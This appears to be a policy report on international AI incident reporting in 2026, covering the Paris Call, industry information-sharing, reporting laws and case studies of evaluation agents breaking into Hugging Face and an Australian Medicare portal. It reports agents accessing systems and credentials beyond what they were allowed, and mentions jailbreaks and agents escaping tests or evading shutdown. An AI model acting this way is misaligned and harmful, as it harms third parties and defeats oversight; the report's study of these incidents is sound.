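On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty people, some in Paris and others by video. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) gives the signatories announced by the Canadian prime minister's office:

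- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Five of the six states had already signed the Call for Control at its launch, so France was the only newcomer. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the leaders of the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part without signing, as did US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, but neither the French nor the Canadian list includes it.

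Macron announced in a post that "we secured commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but this is true at most of the signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This may be why she did not sign. Britain did not sign either, and its reason is harder to guess, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise at the same meeting.

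The EU had no official representative on the list of participants either. The news agency dpa-AFX asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU, which sets common rules in many areas. The EU's absence is especially awkward for early warning, because its code of practice already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents and three of the six signatory states are EU members.

Of the ten companies, OpenAI and Anthropic matter most for frontier AI. Several others make more specialised products, such as Synthesia's video presenters and Black Forest Labs' image generators. At least eight of the ten had sent someone to the lunch in Évian. Google DeepMind and Meta had too, but BetaKit reports that neither Google nor Meta signed in November. No Chinese developer is on the list.

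The largest corporate signatories answer mainly to the US government, which did not sign. Anthropic could in principle warn Norway about a newly discovered danger in one of its models, but after what happened in June, its lawyers might first want to ask Washington whether the company may describe the model's weaknesses to a foreign ministry.

### Published evaluation results

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the three Paris commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of the most advanced models. It will draw on the work of the institutes' network. Evaluators are to look especially at loss of control and malicious use, including hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard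 formats and collect them in a public repository.

The institutes' published results and companies' answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire have been hard to compare, and a standard format would fix that. A repository could at least show, for every model, which tasks the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and which safeguards were on.

But the most worrying results are the least likely to appear. An entry for a new model might give its score on public hacking puzzles and leave the biology row blank, much as the British institute withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Readers would not know whether a blank meant a reassuring result, an alarming one or no test. The repository could reduce this problem by marking blanks as "not tested" or "tested, result withheld", but much more detail would show thieves which model to steal. Governments that need the withheld results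 would have to get them through another arrangement.

The framework also depends on institutions outside the signatory states. Of the six signatories, only Canada and France have their own seats in the institutes' network. Britain, which coordinates the network, did not sign, and neither did the United States, whose institute is best placed to get early access to American models.

### What developers and governments accept responsibility for

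Under the second commitment, developers will tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, and help qualified independent experts evaluate them. Developers will also set up ways to interrupt a system and strengthen their internal oversight. BetaKit says the commitment allows "some" independent testing, which is a fair description because no published account specifies how early the experts will get access or what they may see.

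A company needs incident information to use an off switch well. If a developer in San Francisco runs a thousand agents and one behaves strangely on a Dutch company's server in Rotterdam, the Dutch company may notice before the developer does, and its staff then need to know whom to call.

Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, in order to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. This could help with reporting, because a firm that knows its exposure can decide more quickly what to tell others. It could also discourage reporting if a frank report costs the firm money. Governments would need to combine liability for the damage with some protection for prompt and honest notice, but no such protection appears in the accounts of the Paris Call.

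### Early warning and whistleblowers

The third commitment, the closest to threat intelligence, is to strengthen early-warning mechanisms and the notification of serious incidents. Global News quotes the text as referring to "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which is more specific than the Call for Control. An agent that breaks into a ministry would clearly count, as would one that copies itself to an outside server to avoid being shut down. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice probably would not. That limit is sensible for an urgent channel, because the medical case can wait for an ordinary report.

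The signatories also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, so in November they still had no common office. The text does not appear to specify whether a company would warn its own government, all six governments or the other companies. Other developers could act soonest on a newly discovered jailbreak, while a warning about an attack on a hospital would go first to that hospital's government.

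Governments also plan to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Neither the summit declarations nor the memoranda between allies include such channels. They would give governments a source besides the companies' own accounts, much as WHO can act on a doctor's report before a health ministry notifies it. An engineer who sees a developer hide a serious escape could tell a regulator the same day.

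Geography would limit the protection. Norway can promise to keep an engineer's name secret, but if she works in California and her employer finds out and fires her, Norway cannot get her job back. That would depend on American law, and the American government did not sign. Confidentiality would therefore protect most employees of the leading developers more than the promise of no retaliation would.

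According to ABC Color, the French presidency called this the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response to the risks of advanced models. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since companies had already taken part in the testing discussion at Bletchley and made safety commitments at Seoul. It seems newer that heads of government and chief executives signed a single text that included a promise of early warning.

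### No office, no money and no penalty

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| What is shared? | Reports of serious safety incidents | Non-sensitive test results; warnings and notices of serious incidents |
| What triggers sharing? | A "serious" incident, undefined | A serious incident, with cyber and loss of control as examples |
| By when? | No deadline | No timetable announced |
| Between whom? | Governments and regional organisations; no office named | Governments, companies and, for some results, the public; no office named |
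| Under what protection? | None stated | Sensitive results stay unpublished; confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Who checks? | Nobody yet; the proposed institution would "enable verification" | Outside experts would evaluate models; nobody would check the warnings |

The Call for Control has no budget, and the published accounts of the Paris Call do not mention one. Even a modest warning office would need money for secure equipment, a night duty officer and people who understand the reports. The repository would need staff to ask companies for missing results. Governments could pay for these from existing budgets, but until one does, a warning is likely to go to whichever official the sender knows.

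Neither call includes penalties. Libnanews points out that the Élysée's communiqué on the Paris Call contains none, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His objection is strongest for promises that go against a company's interests, such as letting outsiders test a model before a commercial deadline. It is a little weaker for warnings about shared dangers, because a developer that warns others about a jailbreak can expect useful warnings in return. That incentive disappears when the incident is the developer's own fault, so someone with legal powers needs to ask questions in those cases.

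### The UN's own bodies and the American objection

The UN already has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assembles evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. Baerbock (2025) gave the *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* at the Dialogue's launch on 25 September that year. The Dialogue's co-chairs are Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. One argument for working through the UN is its broad membership. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) reports that 118 countries had no part in any significant international AI governance initiative.

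The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, on the day of the Call for Control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed both. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to work with the panel. He had recently listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

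The panel could help define capability thresholds, since its scientists can discuss what a dangerous test result would look like without negotiating on behalf of a government. The Dialogue would be a natural place for UN members to "explore" the proposed institution. Neither body was set up to receive confidential incident reports or to issue warnings at any hour.

Bengio links many of these efforts. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* identifies him as the panel's co-chair. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, attended the Paris meeting, and founded LawZero, one of the organisations that signed there. His role in both scientific reports should help keep them from accidentally contradicting each other, but governments seeking a second opinion on the risks will often hear from the same person.

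The American government rejected the broader project almost immediately. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States opposes any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. An institution to verify models would have little to verify without American cooperation, because most of the leading developers are American. The other governments could create one without the United States and use access to their markets as leverage, but the United States might retaliate, and a company could release its best model elsewhere first.

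Washington has been less hostile to exchanging warnings. It announced the incident channel with China in the same week as Trump's speech, and Bessent joined the Paris meeting in November. It apparently objects to control by an international body, not to every form of contact. If so, governments would do better to separate incident reporting from the proposed institution, so that the American veto on verification does not also delay a shared list of emergency contacts.

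### Britain's G20 presidency

The next large forum is the G20, whose presidency the UK holds in 2027. Burnham promised at the UN in September 2026 to make AI central to the G20, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. He repeated at the Paris meeting that AI would be a leading topic of the discussions. Britain wants to advance international standards and promote medical uses of AI, including treatments for cancer and dementia, Libnanews reports.

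These plans do not yet include a proposal for incident reporting. The G20's membership is promising for such a proposal because it includes both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Japan and France. But Norway has no seat, Finland is represented only through the EU, and Kenya only through the African Union. The G20 also works by consensus, so a British draft has to be acceptable to a US president who refuses global regulation and to a Chinese government that wants the UN to lead.

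Carney's proposed technology stability board may suit this setting better than a new IAEA. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. That board is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members, mostly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, watch for dangers to the financial system and review one another's rules. An AI version could keep a list of duty officers and agree on which facts to include in a first notice. Britain would be a plausible host for such talks because it runs one of the most experienced AI safety institutes and has signed neither of the autumn's calls.

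## What companies tell each other and their governments

Six governments promised better early warning in the Paris Call, but Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have no frontier developer of their own and rely on others for information. Companies already share some information with one another under a private agreement, and they tell their own governments more, voluntarily or because a law requires it. Most of these arrangements provide no clear way to pass the information to a foreign government.

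### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to create secure ways to share information about AI risks with one another and with governments. The Forum began modestly, by making sure that researchers at the other firms knew about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and OpenAI's published reports on misuse. Its members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what rivals could safely exchange. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed the agreement.

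Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders by then, so six companies take part. All are American or American-owned, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are outside. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or corrupt it, for example through a jailbreak or by planting harmful material in its training data.
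- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be responsible and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The first two categories are threat intelligence, and the third overlaps with evaluation data. Incident reports are not a separate category. A company whose agent had escaped from a test could share the flaw that allowed the escape, but the Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

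The scope is deliberately narrow. Information must concern serious risks to national security or public safety that are specific to frontier AI, so an ordinary phishing email sent to a developer's staff would not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this brings together the engineers who can use the information and spares them many irrelevant messages.

The legal protections deal mainly with competition law and intellectual property. Recipients may use what they receive for nine safety or security purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, planning for incidents, and generating training examples that close a known safety gap. Suppose Anthropic told Microsoft about a jailbreak that splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Microsoft could test its own models against the jailbreak and train a filter to catch it, but could not use what it learned about Anthropic's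 model to design a rival product.

Informing a government is not among the nine purposes. Anthropic could presumably still tell any officials about its own discovery, but Microsoft would probably have to ask Anthropic before warning Britain's AI Security Institute about it. Outsiders cannot be sure, because the Forum has described the agreement but not published its text. Sharing is voluntary, and none of the Forum's descriptions includes a deadline for sharing or a penalty for withholding information.

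### What the six companies have exchanged

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test datasets on *dual-use* prompts, meaning questions that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it said that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements".

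These are the Forum's own claims, and it gives no figures and no example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had reported it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute called the details of how the agreement is used "unclear", and they are only a little clearer now. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's. But the Forum could publish how many warnings were sent, how many members sent them, and how long the recipients took to act, without helping an attacker.

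Some outside evidence suggests that companies use the channel. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models through distillation. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

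The report makes it likely that the channel works, at least when the members have a common enemy. The members also had a strong commercial motive, because American officials reportedly estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the country's laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. Copying is a safety concern too, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would have wanted to stop it anyway. The report is therefore weaker evidence that a company would tell its rivals about an embarrassing flaw in its own model.

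The Forum plans to pilot the exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. As of May 2026, it was still exploring what sharing with governments would be appropriate.

### The Seoul promise to home governments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a separate promise to governments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The original group included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China.

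*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework should set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below the thresholds.

Under Paragraph VII, companies "will" tell the public how they are carrying out these commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. More detailed information that they can't publish "should" still go to "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters.

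If Google found that a model had come close to its threshold for biological weapons, it could publish a general statement and give the score and the method to the US government. This division is useful, and the clause at least names a recipient, which the Bletchley Declaration did not. But it uses "should", which is weaker than the "will" used for public transparency, and it lets the company decide what is appropriate. The paragraph also concerns how a company assesses and manages risk, so it does not require companies to report incidents. The companies promised only "to work toward" sharing information more generally.

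A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain co-hosted the summit and announced the commitments, but it is not the home government of any of the original sixteen companies, because Google DeepMind's London laboratory belongs to an American company. Each company could still choose to treat Britain as a trusted actor. Under the clause, American companies share information with the US government and Zhipu.ai shares it with China's, but neither government promised to share information with the other.

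Companies have carried the loose wording over into their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for important decisions. Anthropic did promise in its 2025 policy to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic level. Google DeepMind said only, in its 2025 framework, that it aimed to share information with appropriate authorities if a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety.

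Anthropic's version worked better as a trigger for warnings because the company had already defined what each level of protection required. An official could ask whether a new model had passed the basic level and get a yes-or-no answer. Google DeepMind's wording had the advantage of not limiting recipients to one country, but a company that believed its safeguards were adequate would have had nothing to send.

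### Testing agreements and foreign partners

Governments that can test a model themselves don't have to wait for the company's summary. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the memoranda went further than the companies' earlier voluntary commitments because they let the government review models.

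On 5 May 2026, the American institute added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

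The American government therefore knows a good deal about its companies' models that the public does not, but it is less clear how much of this it may share with an ally. The 2024 plan to involve the British institute in feedback to the companies implied that the British would see at least some findings. The 2026 announcement does not mention foreign partners, but it says the American institute had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The arrangement with the British may have survived, since the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, though that model was already on public sale.

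Classified testing is another obstacle to sharing. American officials could send a classified finding to Britain or Australia through Five Eyes channels, but most members of the institutes' network are outside that alliance.

Britain's arrangements with developers are voluntary. In July 2025, for instance, OpenAI agreed to share technical information with the British institute in a memorandum that created no legal obligations. A developer can legally refuse Britain access to its next model, as reportedly happened with Claude Mythos 5.1.

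PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the American institute is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that a White House office had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. Reporting to the White House could speed up a warning that needs the president's attention. It could also make companies and allies more careful about what they share, because they gave their information to a technical body in the Commerce Department and may not want it used in a political dispute.

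Other American arrangements are hard to assess from outside. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In December, six signatories of a separate White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models, and to aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor might notice an incident that a company had missed or played down, but the reported terms do not give the government, or anyone abroad, a right to hear about it.

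### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have made some reports compulsory. The table gives the main terms. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's |
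| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| May the recipient share abroad? | Yes, with regulators covered by a confidentiality arrangement | No express provision; it may tell the federal government | Apparently no express provision |

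Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code of practice, a developer that learns its model was involved has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The first report can be short. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The nuclear convention similarly separates the first notice from later updates.

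Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act still binds companies that don't sign. Signatories must send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model by the time they put it on the European market. The EU therefore receives evaluation data on American models under a legal regime, while Britain relies on companies to provide it voluntarily.

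California defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The trigger closest to an early warning covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher *catastrophic risk*, which means, roughly, the possibility of a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

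SB 53 gives the state some information before anything goes wrong. The largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A report could therefore cover a model that writes code inside a laboratory long before customers have access to it. The law also requires companies to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

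If thieves copied the weights of a leading model from a data centre in California and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident under SB 53, and probably not under the New York law either. But if the model was on sale in Europe and the developer had signed the code, the developer would report the theft to the AI Office within five days of learning of it.

The AI Office could send the report to Britain or Japan only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 78 of the Act sets this condition for the European Commission and EU governments when they exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The memoranda between Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States do not include the EU. A general EU arrangement with the members of the institutes' network would be a fairly easy improvement, because the reports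 already exist and the Act allows the exchange.

A company's report to California could also reach Britain. The Office of Emergency Services could send it to the federal government, and the American institute could then pass it on under its memorandum. Two sets of officials would have to decide to forward the report, and the company would already have had up to fifteen days to write it. Britain has no comparable reporting duty for frontier developers, so its own law would give it little to share in return.

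### What a frank report can cost

A company that tells a government about a weakness in its product may find the product withdrawn. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (*War on the Rocks*, 2026) that the American government made Anthropic take down Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, on 12 June, and that access returned on 30 June. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the trigger a narrow jailbreak. Whoever found the jailbreak, other developers with a similar flaw now have a reason to fix it quietly before telling anyone.

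Companies that disclose incidents may also be sued over them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack its models had carried out on Hugging Face in July. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses the company of public nuisance and unfair competition for failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI had disclosed the attack, and its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. Bonta could reasonably reply that immunity for every company that discloses an incident would remove much of the incentive to secure tests. A law could stop courts from using a company's report as evidence but still let them punish the carelessness if the state proved it by other means.

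Hersman identifies a legal obstacle to sharing abroad. Export-control laws restrict information that could help someone make certain weapons, and detailed results from testing a model on nerve agents may fall under them. A company that sends such results to the wrong recipient risks civil penalties or even prosecution. Its lawyers will tend to advise against sharing them, although a foreign government may need to know exactly what the model got right.

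She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent American body where cleared staff from companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information. Companies would supply suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about capabilities, but not identifiable user logs. The government would tell them what hostile groups are trying to do. Regulators and police could not use the shared information to punish a company, and legal safe harbours would reduce its liability if it acted in good faith.

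Companies also want intelligence from governments. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling on governments to share intelligence and coordinate cyber defence internationally, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). A developer that knew a state laboratory was interested in a particular family of toxins could watch for questions about them, instead of waiting to notice a suspicious conversation among millions.

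For other countries, the center's value would depend on its links abroad. Hersman thinks a jointly run international body would take too long to negotiate. She would begin with the existing partnership between the American and British institutes, and perhaps extend it to the rest of the Five Eyes if the partners could manage the export controls. Her plan is realistic, but it would most help the countries that already have the best access. She also expects the group of cleared company staff to stay small and include only US citizens, so a British engineer at Google DeepMind might be unable to read a warning about her own model.

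### Near misses and the Shared AI Findings Exchange

Almost all the legal duties to report begin only after harm occurs, so they don't cover *near misses*, which are events that could have done harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might try to leave its test environment and fail only because it lacks one password. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting, because a broad legal definition might make companies cautious about sharing early signs of trouble.

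On 4 August 2026, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 technology organisations, announced a proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* sets out the draft principles. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and anyone affected would get timely notice. Participants would examine each case together, including the model and the people and tools around it. The exchange could then publish tests and detection rules for everybody to use, and no single vendor would control its findings.

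Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part. When a program has an ordinary flaw, its maker issues a patch and the flaw gets a public reference number. When an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have, it often hasn't exploited a particular flaw, and it may behave differently the next time. News of a successful break-in gets out, but when an agent tests a boundary and fails, the only record is in its developer's logs. Other companies running similar agents could learn from that record before one of their own agents succeeds.

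Near misses are also easier to share, because they have no victim who might sue, and they show which safeguard worked. But Krell goes a little too far in ranking them above everything else. If an agent has broken into a hospital, the most important warning that day is about the break-in. Near misses are better for finding patterns over months. A company running a million agents might log thousands of blocked actions a day, most of them harmless mistakes such as a wrong file name, so SAFE would need a rule for which ones to send.

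Aviation has a way to get such reports from people who fear punishment. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names. If a pilot files within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach, though not for a crime or an accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and treats whether reports go to a regulator or another agency as one of the main design decisions. SAFE promises confidentiality in its draft, but as a private body it can't waive a government's penalties.

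Information could cross borders more easily through SAFE than through the government channels, since companies in Seoul and San Francisco could read the same detection rule on the same day. SAFE's draft principles do not give governments a particular role. If an agent tried and failed to enter a Dutch ministry's server, the ministry should get a notice as an affected organisation, but a Danish ministry with the same server might have to wait for the published guidance.

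## Who was told when AI agents crossed borders in 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents from American laboratories accessed, or tried to access, computer systems they had no permission to use, including some that belonged to foreign governments. By then governments had signed four summit declarations and several memoranda on the risks of advanced AI, so the incidents are a fair test of whether those texts help warnings reach the people who need them.

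### Hugging Face, where the victim spoke first

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, during a hacking evaluation on 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood, two American groups that study the risks of AI, published theirs the same day. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

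These disclosures were public, so a foreign ministry could learn about the attack as any newspaper reader could, and could read a detailed explanation 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. OpenAI may have briefed American officials privately before that, but no agreement then in force required the company to tell a foreign government, or required the US government to pass the news on. At Seoul, OpenAI had promised to share sensitive details of its risk management with its home government, but the promise did not cover incidents.

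The law would have required little more reporting. California requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is more likely to apply, though a company could dispute whether it covers a model in an internal test.

The four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's finding would have mattered more if the victim had been a Chinese ministry, because during that time nobody could have told the Chinese government whose agents they were.

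### A government institute reports on itself

In early August, while OpenAI was still investigating, Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned actions that agents had taken in the institute's own tests. It could publish this early because it had run the tests itself and didn't have to wait for a developer to tell it what had happened. Publishing the report also let every member of the institutes' network read the findings at the same time, including Kenya and Japan, which have no Five Eyes channel to Britain.

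None of Britain's memoranda required the report. It shows that an institute can act quickly when it holds the facts itself and is willing to accept the embarrassment of publishing them. A public report is a good way to warn other testers that their environments may leak, but a poor way to tell a hospital that an agent has accessed its files or to describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

An institute that is open about accidents still depends on developers for access to their next model, so other institutes may consider whether publishing would put their own access at risk.

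### The Medicare portal

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began checking its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims and found one in Australia. On 18 June, an experimental model researching public spending on medicines had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. The model was not meant for release and lacked the usual safeguards. It opened non-public files, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it saw anyone's medical records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

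The fullest record of who knew what is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned them into a timeline. The table below adds the Guardian's findings on how Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, handled the news, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

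| Date in Australia, 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal; neither OpenAI nor the agency notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not mention it |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
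| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily check |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
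| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, speaking in New York, tells the public |

Bot Mutiny puts the delay at 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. That count mixes two time zones, since it was already 19 June in Canberra when the agent got in. By either country's calendar, the gap was 83 days. The time difference probably also explains why Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) says OpenAI knew on 11 August, a day earlier than the tabled documents suggest.

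For the first 54 of the 83 days, nobody knew about the intrusion, and a duty to notify cannot make a company report what it has not noticed. Better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government could have shortened this period. Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion. For the other 29 days, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not. A notification duty could have removed nearly all of this delay.

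According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed report. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The company had some reason to wait, because early findings in an investigation are often wrong.

### The wrong form and the wrong inbox

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Committee members asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon replied that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach "the technical counterparties", and added that this was not good enough.

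The email shows what he meant. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", the term an outside researcher would use for a flaw in a website, so Services Australia spent its first working days checking whether the flaw was real. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion, which calls for different people and different questions, such as what the intruder took and whether it had entered anyone else's systems. A standard form with a box for intrusions by the sender's own model would have made that hard to miss.

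OpenAI also wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials (passwords and similar keys). But the company's public account of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of that account. An agency that had trusted the email might have put off changing its passwords. The first notice was unreliable even after a month of investigation, which weakens the case for having waited.

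Kwon told the inquiry that he did not think staff had used AI to draft the email, but that he would check. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* says the Guardian then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text and that people had reviewed the final version.

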